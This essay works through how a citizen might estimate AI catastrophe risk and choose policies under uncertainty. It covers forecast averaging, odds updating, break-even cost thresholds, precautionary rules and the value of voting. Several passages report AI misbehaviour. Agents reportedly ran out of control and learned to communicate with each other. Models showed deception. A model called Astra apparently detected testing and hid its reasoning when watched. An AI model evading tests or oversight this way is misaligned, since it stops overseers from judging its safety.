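The geometric mean makes more sense when the figures are rough estimates of the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If two people guess that a jar holds 100 and 10,000 beans, the geometric mean of 1,000 is a more natural compromise than the arithmetic mean of 5,050. Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds to combine the opinions of equally good colleagues, and some evidence suggests that it works well on ordinary questions.

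The choice matters a great deal in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist. He took Carlsmith's list of steps, assumed that someone builds human-level AI, and asked 42 people, mostly from communities that worry about AI, for the probability of each remaining step. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by computer, taking the answer for each step from a randomly chosen person. Just over half of these forecasts were below 3%, while around one in twenty was 50% or more. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, which he gave as the best estimate.

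Many of the forecasts are low because they multiply the probabilities of several steps, and one low probability keeps the product low however high the others are. Four steps at 60% and a fifth at 10% give about 1.3%. Adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product at 1.3%, since no probability can exceed 100% to offset the 10%.

Critics accepted this but objected to the geometric mean. One calculated that the ordinary average of the same artificial forecasts was 9.65%, and argued that this is the figure to bet on if each forecast describes a world we might be living in. So much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of average. Others objected that the essay relied entirely on a model in which many things must all go wrong. The economist acknowledged that he had left uncertainty about the model itself for another essay.

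He also said that any single average misses his point, and here he has a good case. He imagines a district where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those houses each have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. A buyer who doesn't know who wired a particular house may put its chance of fire at 10%, but no house in the district has a 10% risk. The buyer should find out who did the wiring. The critics can agree and still say that, until then, 10% is the right number for deciding how much to pay for insurance.

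The urns seem the better comparison for a non-expert choosing between Hinton's side and LeCun's, because the two sides have different pictures of what AI is, and if one is roughly right, the other is badly wrong. That favours the arithmetic mean and a figure of around 5%. Someone who thinks both experts are making rough guesses about the same small number has a reason to go nearer to 1%. Neither method supports one in a million unless the person has a good reason to ignore the first expert.

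### A range, or no opinion at all

It would be odd for someone with such poor evidence to defend 5% against 4%. Many philosophers think that such a person should hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities rather than a single number. A range of 0.1% to 20%, for instance, fairly describes what someone might think after hearing both sides, and is unlikely to be mistaken for a measurement.

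New evidence can widen a range of probabilities. If evidence doubles the odds, a range of 0.1% to 20% becomes 0.2% to 33%. The odds at the top are still about 250 times those at the bottom, and no amount of evidence changes that ratio as long as the same likelihood ratio applies to both ends. The two probabilities come together only when the evidence is strong enough to push both close to 0% or both close to 100%. Someone who admits complete ignorance with a range from 0% to 100% will still have that range after any evidence short of proof. A useful range therefore has to exclude some possibilities from the beginning, which takes the kind of judgement the range seemed to avoid.

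The other alternative is to suspend judgement. In the ordinary sense, this means neither believing nor disbelieving that AI will cause a catastrophe, and almost everyone who gives 5% or 20% is already doing that. A juror who thinks a defendant is probably innocent but isn't sure has also suspended judgement. A stricter version means having no credence at all, and it's doubtful that people can do this. Someone who claims to have no opinion could be asked whether they would rather win a prize if AI wipes out humanity this century or if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, assuming they could collect it either way. If they choose the coin, they are acting as if the risk were below one in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

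Hinton does something in between. He says nobody can estimate the risk, but according to NDTV, he also said in September that it would be "very foolish" to assume it was only 1%. That second claim needs some support, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it isn't obvious why 10% is reasonable and 1% is foolish.

### Revising after the summer of 2026

The rule for updating any starting credence is to convert it to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio of what has been observed. A credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Observing an event that is twice as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't changes the odds to 2 to 19, which is a credence of 2/(2 + 19), or about 9.5%.

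The break-in at Hugging Face and this summer's other incidents with AI agents are the obvious evidence to test this on. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese report on Hinton's interview with the *Guardian*, he said that a few years ago people thought it pure fantasy that groups of AIs would run out of control and learn to communicate with each other, and that all of it has now happened.

The case for a high ratio is that a takeover would require systems that act against their makers' wishes and get past their controls. Early, clumsy examples would be likely if such systems are on the way, but surprising if AI were going to remain an obedient tool.

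LeCun's explanation supports a low ratio. If the agents did what their developers asked and the enclosures leaked, similar accidents would happen in a world where AI never threatens human survival, since companies in a hurry make mistakes with every technology. People might also avoid a catastrophe by bringing dangerous AI under control, and alarming incidents would happen in that world too. The ratio could even fall below 1, because public failures prompt companies and governments to act, and a system able to cause a catastrophe might be better at avoiding detection.

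| Interpretation | Chance of such incidents if a catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | A credence of 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI would rarely do this | 90% | 30% | 3 | 14% |
| Fairly common even in a safe world | 90% | 45% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Leaky enclosures, to be expected anyway | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| Useful early warnings | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 4.0% |

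These probabilities are illustrative, but the third column limits what anyone can reasonably claim. Since no probability exceeds 100%, a person who thinks such incidents had a 50% chance of happening in a safe world can't give them a ratio above 2. Someone who began at 5% and felt sure of doom by August must have thought the incidents almost impossible in a safe world, or else overreacted to the news. Several incidents in one summer are also weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, because they may share a cause, such as a new generation of models or the same careless way of testing them. A ratio between 1 and 2 seems easiest to defend, and it would leave someone who began at 5% still below 10%.

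Hinton's headline figure was 10% to 20% in 2024, and DoNews reports that it was still the same this October, for the coming decades. But his timeline has shortened. 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), another Chinese report, quotes him as saying that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less. This could by itself explain why he accepts 10% for a single decade. A total risk of 15% spread evenly over 40 years is about 4% per decade, but if it all falls in the next ten years, the risk for that decade is 15%.

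His total may be unchanged because he expected incidents like these and had already allowed for them. Or he may use the number to convey that the risk is serious, as he told the *Guardian*, in which case nobody should expect new evidence to change it.

In 2023, Carlsmith wrote that he expected many people, including himself, to feel more worried once they could see very capable AI up close, and he argued that they should therefore be more worried already. Someone who knows which way new evidence will shift their view has no reason to wait for it. If a person's credences are consistent, their current credence equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

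In the second row of the table, a person who starts the summer at 5% should put the chance of such incidents at about 47% (0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 45%). If the incidents happen, their credence rises to 9.5%. If the summer is quiet, it must fall to about 0.9%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 5%. So a person who wouldn't lower their credence after a quiet summer can't consistently raise it after an eventful one.

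By the same principle, someone at 5% can expect at most a one in ten chance of later reasonably holding a credence of 50% or more. Otherwise the average of their possible future credences, weighted by likelihood, would be above 5%. Someone who says "5%" but thinks it quite likely that they will be terrified in three years should raise their figure now if they expect the fear to come from learning more. If they only expect to be caught up in a general panic, they can leave it where it is.

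## Deciding what to support when the probability stays unknown

A citizen who puts the risk anywhere from 0.1% to 20% still has to choose which AI policies to support, and can often do so without a more precise estimate. The couple planning an outdoor wedding didn't need to know the exact chance of rain, only whether it was above 30%. A voter can likewise look for the level of risk at which an AI proposal becomes worth supporting.

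### The break-even sum

Suppose a safety measure would cost the United States $34 billion. American agencies generally value a life at $10 million when they set health and safety rules, as Gilson (2026) explains in an article for Stanford's business school. With 340 million people to protect,

smallest worthwhile cut in risk = cost / (people protected × value per life)

= $34 billion / (340 million × $10 million) = 1 in 100,000.

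The $10 million reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people each pay $100 for a measure that removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

This threshold applies to the reduction in risk, so nobody needs to know the exact size of the risk. The risk only has to be at least as large as the required reduction.

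| Share of the risk that the measure removes | The $34 billion is worth spending if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10% |

Someone who puts the risk between 0.1% and 20% can support the measure if they think it would remove at least a hundredth of the risk, because even their lowest figure is then high enough to justify it. If they think it would remove only a thousandth, the threshold is 1%, which falls inside their range, and they can't decide without a better estimate.

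The threshold depends on the other numbers. A measure that costs $34 billion every year for ten years has to reduce the risk by ten times as much. Counting all eight billion people in the world, even at $1 million each, lowers the threshold for a single $34 billion expense to about 1 in 235,000.

### What the sum leaves out

The cut in risk from a measure is the chance of catastrophe without it minus the chance with it. A p(doom) doesn't clearly give either number. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on risk estimates illustrated this with asteroids. If astronomers put the chance of an impact at 2%, everyone understands this as the chance if nobody deflects the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their products controllable in order to sell them. A new rule might therefore only require what companies would have done anyway, in which case it would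 not reduce the risk.

A measure can also delay benefits. About three million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, each year of delay would mean 1.5 million more deaths, or 0.44% of the population. To offset those deaths, a policy that delayed AI by a year would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.44 percentage points, over 400 times the earlier threshold. This estimate of the loss is high, because no technology would halve the death rate in its first year, and most of the people it saved would be old, whereas extinction would kill children too.

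In slides from November 2025, the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers how much risk people should accept from an AI that greatly speeds up economic growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone (Jones 2025). If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich they are, people should accept a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds less than the one before, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or below. It rises to 25% even in this second case if AI would also halve death rates, because only a person's total risk of dying matters in this calculation, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

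People who care whether humanity continues will reject that last step, because cancer has never threatened to kill everyone at once. The 25% also comes from comparing AI with no AI at all. Most actual proposals would delay AI, so they would sacrifice only a few years of its benefits.

Finally, a measure can create new dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. A rule that lowered the risk of an AI takeover by 0.5 percentage points but raised the risk of another catastrophe by 0.6 wouldn't be worth having even if it cost nothing. Omitting these dangers is the most serious gap in the calculation, because a person who doesn't know whether a measure raises or lowers the total risk can't use the threshold.

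### How much Jones would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and calculates what a country should pay to make it safer. He notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP in responding to Covid-19, which killed around 0.3% of those at risk, and that many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year.

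His model has one typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety, and who cares only about their own life. In the main version,

- the risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives once, after ten years;
- money can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of average consumption.

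| Version of the model | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, including risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In about a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it.

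These shares look much too high when one applies the break-even sum to Jones's own figures, a check that does not appear in his paper. In the main version, money can remove half of a 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP removes half of that, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, this reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs about $85,000. Even the first dollars, which reduce the risk most, each buy only about 41 cents' worth of safety. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost roughly $134,000 per person and cut the risk by 0.33 points, which is worth $33,000.

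The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. With all ten years counted and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, a country should start paying only if the risk over the decade is above about 2.5%.

Spending on safety may still be worthwhile after that correction. An estimate of 5% is still above the threshold. Jones's assumption about what money can achieve is also a guess, and the first few billion dollars may buy far more safety than a model of the whole economy implies. On his assumption, $34 billion would cut a 1% risk by about 4 in a million, less than half the reduction needed to break even. A well-designed measure that was three times as effective would be worth its cost. A citizen therefore has as much reason to ask whether a particular measure works as to ask how large the risk is. Jones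 doesn't claim to know the right amount to spend, though he told Gilson that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### One per cent and one in a trillion

Many people distrust arguments that multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal hell outweighs anything they would give up by believing. Philosophers call a modern version Pascal's mugging. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps increasing the reward until, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest, it is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal always chose the option with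 the highest expected value, he would have to hand the wallet over.

With ordinary values for lives, and counting only Americans alive today, small probabilities don't have this power.

| Cut in the risk of everyone's death | Most that it is worth paying |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $34 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion |
| 1 in a million | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | $3,400 |

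A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the whole country would justify spending about the price of a decent laptop. Pascal's mugging works only when the stakes have no limit. If extinction would also prevent a trillion trillion future lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it saves a trillion lives on average, which outweighs everything else a government does. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to object to that calculation, but Jones's main version and the break-even sum give no weight to future generations. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic action. They reply that nobody has good grounds for the 1% figure, which is a different objection from Pascal's mugging.

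People routinely act on chances well below 1%. Richard Chappell, in *X-Risk Agnosticism*, puts the chance that a given nuclear reactor fails catastrophically in his lifetime below one in a thousand, and would still want it to have safety engineers. As a rough limit, he suggests that society should invest something in preventing a global catastrophe unless it can put the chance below one in a million. He also rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on it.

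People also can't tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, and for every story that unlikely in which paying saves the world, someone can invent an equally likely one in which paying destroys it. At 1%, there is normally some evidence, and it doesn't automatically cancel out. Chappell treats a promise as less credible the more it offers, so that a larger reward doesn't help the mugger, and finds the stakes of human extinction much more believable than those the mugger claims.

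The charge can still apply to particular measures. A measure should be judged by the chance that it makes the difference, so a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe is a bad use of money even if the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. Intuition is a poor guide to such probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%.

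### Chappell's minimal argument

People who distrust all these numbers may prefer an argument that hardly uses them. Chappell (2026) offers one in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, addressed to those who think the subject isn't worth discussing. The argument has four premises.

1. *Superintelligence is a matter of time.* Nothing in principle prevents people from building AI far more capable than themselves, and nobody should assume that politics will stop them. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years.
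2. *The stakes are extremely high.* Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. *Slower progress is dangerous too.* Even if AI never makes a sudden leap, people could gradually lose control of their future.
4. *We should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind.* A 1% chance that people will develop, within ten years, a technology they can't be confident of surviving is enough to make the risk credible.

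He concludes that AI risk urgently calls for more research and for precautions, and leaves open which precautions.

An AI researcher who commented on the post rejected the first premise. He argued that the chance of superintelligence in an average decade is far below 1%, and that today's language models can't identify and efficiently learn the skills they lack. He compared the present excitement to that of the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace was already warning against exaggerated hopes for Charles Babbage's planned computer. A century passed before engineers completed the first general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell replied that this isn't an average decade, because the present is surely among the hundred greatest periods of progress in computing before superintelligence. He added that Lovelace's contemporaries could reasonably have given rapid progress a 1% chance even while expecting to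 get stuck soon.

The same critic thinks further work on AI safety is a poor use of charity, because companies, universities and governments already fund a lot of it, and because nobody can study a machine that doesn't exist. The existing funding is a reason to check what an extra dollar would achieve, but not to ignore the risk. The second argument goes too far, because developers have already observed some deception in leading models and test for it. Researchers can therefore study at least one of the behaviours people fear, though perhaps not in the form it would take in a superintelligent system.

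Another commenter put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. He favoured some research but saw no urgency. By the break-even calculation, that is reasonable if his estimate is right, because removing the risk entirely would be worth only $340 million to Americans. But such a low estimate requires great confidence. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving in that time, his estimate implies at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that it then kills everyone within the decade.

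Chappell's argument is hard to reject because its claim is so modest. A person who "can't be confident" of surviving something might put the danger at 0.1% or at 50%. This lack of confidence is enough to justify research and cheap precautions, but not to choose between light and strict rules.

### What a government can justify

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should have to justify its probability estimates to the people it restricts. This requirement matters much more for a burdensome rule than for a research grant. They consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state shouldn't restrict freedom based on contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would hurt the businesses and researchers who use them. The government would have to justify that harm with a probability estimate, and Narayanan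 and Kapoor think nobody can defend such an estimate.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they propose two tests for policy. It should be acceptable to people with very different values, and it should help, or at least do no harm, if its main assumptions turn out to be false. They list many "no regret" measures that they think pass:

- funding for research on AI risks;
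- transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems;
- protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers;
- compulsory reports of harmful incidents;
- early warning systems, and defences against known dangers.

They returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, lists its three objections to extraordinary measures: they respond to expected harms rather than demonstrated ones, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government procedures.

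One reader pointed out that uncertainty also undercuts Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions are needless and harmful. The reader agreed that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

The demand for justification also applies in both directions. A family living next to a chemical plant can reasonably refuse to rely on the owner's belief that his tanks won't burst. If advanced AI might kill people who never agreed to the danger, its developers owe them a justification too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that engineers can demonstrate what a burst tank does, whereas catastrophe from AI remains speculation. The two sides therefore disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when neither can prove its case, and no probability estimate can settle that disagreement.

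Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some choices can't satisfy everyone. Making powerful AI widely available would prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but it could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend that governments cautiously encourage wide availability for now and prepare to change course. But no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Their recommendation makes sense only to someone who thinks uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, so they too rely on a rough probability here.

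They also do not oppose every restriction. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan writes that human control could break down if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop, with no people involved. He calls this process a more important and more manageable target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

### Rules for choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who can't assign probabilities to outcomes. The best known is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed it would never cross a road, because they might be killed. It also can't rank options that share the same worst outcome, as they do here. Extinction remains possible even if a government halts AI development, because somebody might break the law or build the system abroad.

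The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases where it seems sensible, and treats this restricted rule as the core of the precautionary principle. He borrows three conditions from John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic, which excludes the mugger's stories.

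AI meets the first condition fairly well. The second is the hardest to meet, because a healthy 30-year-old may not mind waiting for new medicines but a cancer patient will. The third also causes problems if caution could itself lead to disaster. Someone who thinks a halt in America would let a dictatorship build superintelligence first sees unacceptable outcomes whether or not America halts, so Gardiner's principle doesn't favour either choice.

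The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to strong precautionary principles in general. A government that must forbid anything that might cause serious harm would have to forbid AI, because it might kill people, and also forbid banning AI, because a ban might deprive people of cures. Under a weak version of the principle, lack of proof is no excuse for refusing cheap precautions. This version avoids the contradiction but settles few disputes. Sunstein accepts special caution about catastrophes of unknown probability, as long as people also take into account the costs and dangers of the precautions.

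Robust choice means choosing a policy that does acceptably in every future one takes seriously, even if it is the best in none of them. One version is to minimise regret, the gap between the actual outcome and the outcome of the best choice. With AI, this tends to favour caution. On the generous assumption used earlier, a needless one-year halt would lead to 1.5 million American deaths, while failing to call a halt that would have prevented extinction would lead to 340 million. The result reverses if a halt makes extinction more likely.

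How robust a policy is also depends on which futures people consider. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, and also argues that controlling AI systems won't keep people safe unless the systems have the right aims. If the paper is right, defences that take ten years to build could come too late.

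Another approach is to keep options open. *Radical Optionality*, also from LawAI, an institute for law and AI, sees a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as farming or industry did, with deep uncertainty about how. It proposes that governments build the capacity to respond to many different futures before they know which one is coming. Suppose there is a 2% chance of discovering something in the next few years that makes stopping a dangerous project worth $1 trillion. The ability to stop it quickly is then worth up to $20 billion today, even though the government will probably never use it.

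### Three policies compared

Much of the public argument is about three broad policies. The first is mandatory testing, in which independent experts examine the most capable systems before release and can block dangerous ones. The second is a conditional pause on building more capable systems, which begins or ends when specified conditions are met. The third is to pass no new rules and rely on existing law and the companies' own caution.

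| Way of deciding | Outside testing | Conditional pause | No new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even sum | Worth $34 billion if it cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 | Worth a year's delay if it cuts the risk by 0.44 points, or less if AI's benefits are smaller | Best only if the other two miss their thresholds |
| Public justification | Fairly easy, since most companies can carry on working | Hard, unless a visible warning sign triggers it | Easy to justify to developers, harder to people exposed to the risk |
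| Maximin | No answer, since extinction remains possible | No answer, for the same reason | No answer, for the same reason |
| Gardiner's principle | In favour, since people give up little | In favour only if people can do without the delayed benefits and a pause brings no comparable danger | Against, if the danger is realistic |
| Robust choice | Acceptable in most futures, if the tests work | Excellent in some futures and costly in others | Good only if AI proves manageable |
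| Keeping options open | Provides evidence for later decisions | Buys time, but a country may not regain a lost lead | Leaves the government slow to respond |

The main argument for new rules is about competition. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, gives OpenAI credit for halting its biggest training run for a few weeks after its model Astra proved extremely good at hacking. But since 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Each company can reason that if it slows down, a less careful one will take the lead. Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has no reason to worry about this, and may reasonably fear that new rules would mostly protect large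 companies from small ones.

Outside testing does best in the table, but its value depends on whether the tests reveal anything. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A law that required tests but gave nobody the power to act on the results would have changed little. Such a law could even do harm if the public took a completed test as proof of safety.

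A pause has become a serious proposal. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A pause need not take away the AI people already use. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while businesses and scientists kept finding new uses for the existing ones, so fewer benefits would be lost during the delay.

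People who agree that the danger is real disagree about whether to pause AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. He would resume development only if that attempt failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

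The citizen with a range of 0.1% to 20% will find it harder to decide on a pause than on testing. If a one-year pause would remove a tenth of the risk, and the generous estimate of AI's medical benefits is right, the pause is worthwhile only if the risk is above 4.4%, well inside the range. If the benefits are a tenth as large, the threshold is 0.44%, and most of the range lies above it. If a pause would merely let a more reckless developer take the lead, it isn't worthwhile at any level of risk.

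## Whether one person's effort is worth making

A citizen who supports outside testing, or a pause, may still see no point in acting, because one person's effort seems too small to matter or because nobody can tell whether it would help or do harm. People often confuse these objections, but answering one doesn't answer the other. If a letter to a representative has more effect than it seems to, that should encourage only someone who is fairly sure the letter asks for the right thing.

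### Why study a question that one vote can't decide?

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters know so little because each vote is one among so many. In a passage that the blogger DBx (2017) reproduces, he describes a citizen's vote as "lost in a sea of other votes". A citizen benefits from a well-informed electorate without learning anything, and can't make up for a badly informed one by studying alone. So citizens don't bother to study, which economists call rational ignorance. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections*, a textbook chapter, extends the idea to voting itself, which people will skip if it is too burdensome or if they think their vote won't be decisive. On this view, spending thirty evenings reading about AI risk before an election is a waste of time unless the reader enjoys it.

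Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan replied in 2007 that many people vote to benefit others as well as themselves, which changes the calculation. Suppose 100 million people vote, and the polls suggest that the result could be anything from a ten-point win for one candidate to a ten-point win for the other, with every margin equally likely. The lead then lies somewhere in a range of 20 million votes, so one more vote has about a 1 in 20 million chance of changing the winner. Suppose also that the better candidate's AI policy would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. On the values in the break-even sum, that is worth $34 billion to Americans, so the vote is worth

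$34 billion / 20 million = $1,700.

Nearly all of the expected benefit of a vote goes to other people. The voter's own share is far less than a cent, so Downs is right about voters who care only about themselves. The size of the country hardly affects the total benefit, because with ten times as many voters, each has a tenth of the chance of deciding the result, but ten times as many people benefit.

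A week before the 2008 presidential election, Gelman, Edlin and Nate Silver estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter, and practically zero in states that one party was sure to win.

The $1,700 also assumes that the voter picks the better candidate. A vote for the worse one does $1,700 of damage, so the vote of someone who is right half the time is worth nothing on average. If a voter is right 60% of the time, the vote is worth $340 (0.6 × $1,700 − 0.4 × $1,700). At 70% it is worth $680. Reading that raises a voter's accuracy from 60% to 70% is therefore worth $340 to everyone else, which is a fair return on a few evenings.

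Reading about AI risk may not improve anyone's judgement of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants studied the question for eight weeks and barely changed their estimates. But even without knowing how large the risk is, a voter can find out in a few evenings whether a candidate's testing law would give anyone the power to act on the results. Many elections offer no real choice on AI, though, and in those a better understanding of it won't change the value of a vote.

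In *The Paradox of Voting*, Steelman denies that voting is a moral duty. He argues that one vote "almost certainly will not affect the well-being of others" and that an hour of volunteering would probably do more good. He is right to ask what else a person could do with the hour. In a state where the result is certain, volunteering surely does more good. But in a close election, a vote may be worth casting even though it almost certainly won't change the result, just as insurance can be worth buying even though the house almost certainly won't burn down.

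### Small chances of large effects

Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, objected to the advice to ignore very small chances. He used an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With about 200 million Americans at the time, voting was worthwhile if the better candidate would bring the average American a benefit more than half as large as the cost of voting. He also argued that someone whose work has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a single death can perhaps reasonably ignore it, but most of us would expect a nuclear engineer to think hard about the same chance of causing a million deaths. In both cases, the large number of people affected roughly offsets the small chance.

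An act that will probably change nothing can still do harm on average, though people who want to ignore small chances often add that one person's act makes no difference. Kagan (2011) considers a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher orders another crate after every 25th sale, so most purchases don't affect how many chickens the farm raises. But a customer who doesn't know how many chickens have been sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so each purchase causes the raising of one chicken on average. Kagan generalises this to any case in which *n* people act and one of them, nobody knows which, triggers a bad result of size *B*. Each person has a 1/*n* chance of being the trigger, so the expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*.

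The same reasoning would apply to letters. If a representative's staff raised a subject with a minister each time 25 letters about it arrived, most letters would have no effect, but every 25th would prompt the staff to raise it. Someone who didn't know how many letters had arrived would have a reason to write, because theirs might be the 25th.

### Systems with slack

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that Kagan has the probability wrong. He describes a man called Richard who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard makes 20,000 each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, 5,000 more than usual. By Kagan's reasoning, each purchase has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase, so it adds one shirt on average. But anyone who knows Richard's business knows that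 sales will almost certainly stop well short of 18,000. The chance that one purchase triggers the increase is therefore close to zero, and so is its expected effect.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain slack of this kind at every stage, such as meat that goes out of date in a shop and becomes dog food. The buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. He compares them to a candidate's dependable lead in an election. In the calculation for the 100 million voters, one vote had a 1 in 20 million chance of deciding the result only because the polls were close enough that a tie was possible. If one candidate had been reliably ahead by five to ten points, an extra vote would have had almost no chance of deciding it.

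In his blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Chappell argues that the Budolfson argument can't show that joint action is worthwhile while individual action is pointless, because the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are equally reasons for the whole group not to bother. He asks how many people would have to change their behaviour to break through the buffer. In Richard's case, 500 fans who agreed to buy an extra shirt each would also achieve nothing, because sales would still be below 18,000. If 5,000 fans might agree, sales could reach 18,000 and each fan's purchase might matter.

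So the value of a small effort depends on how much people know about the distance to the threshold. A resident who writes to a government that has already announced its decision and has the votes to pass it is like Richard's customer. Someone who writes while a committee is evenly divided is closer to Kagan's. AI legislation in 2026 is probably somewhere in between in most countries, because the subject has become prominent so quickly that few people can predict how many legislators would support a given measure. That uncertainty makes planning harder, but it also makes it less likely that a letter has no chance of changing the outcome.

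### Helping without making the difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks both sides in this debate assume too much. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) discusses an example of Parfit's in which ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will go to the men, who will share the water equally. All the pints together would end the suffering, but one pint gives each man a single extra drop, which he can't feel. There seems to be no threshold at which one more pint would matter.

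Nefsky argues that pouring in a pint can still help. Her summary of this view in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) distinguishes contributions that make progress towards an outcome from superfluous ones. Roughly, a pint can help as long as the men might go thirsty partly because too few people gave water. If the cart is already certain to carry enough, or certain to stay nearly empty, another pint is useless. On this account, someone can play a real part in a result that would have been the same without them.

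Critics doubt that an act's effects can give anyone a reason to do it if things will go no better as a result, a worry that *What Is the Point of Helping?* takes up. Nefsky's account also doesn't show how much an act would help. A nurse may conclude from it that joining a march for AI regulation would help, but the nurse also has to know whether it would help more than an extra shift at the hospital, and that comparison seems to require an estimate of what the march would change.

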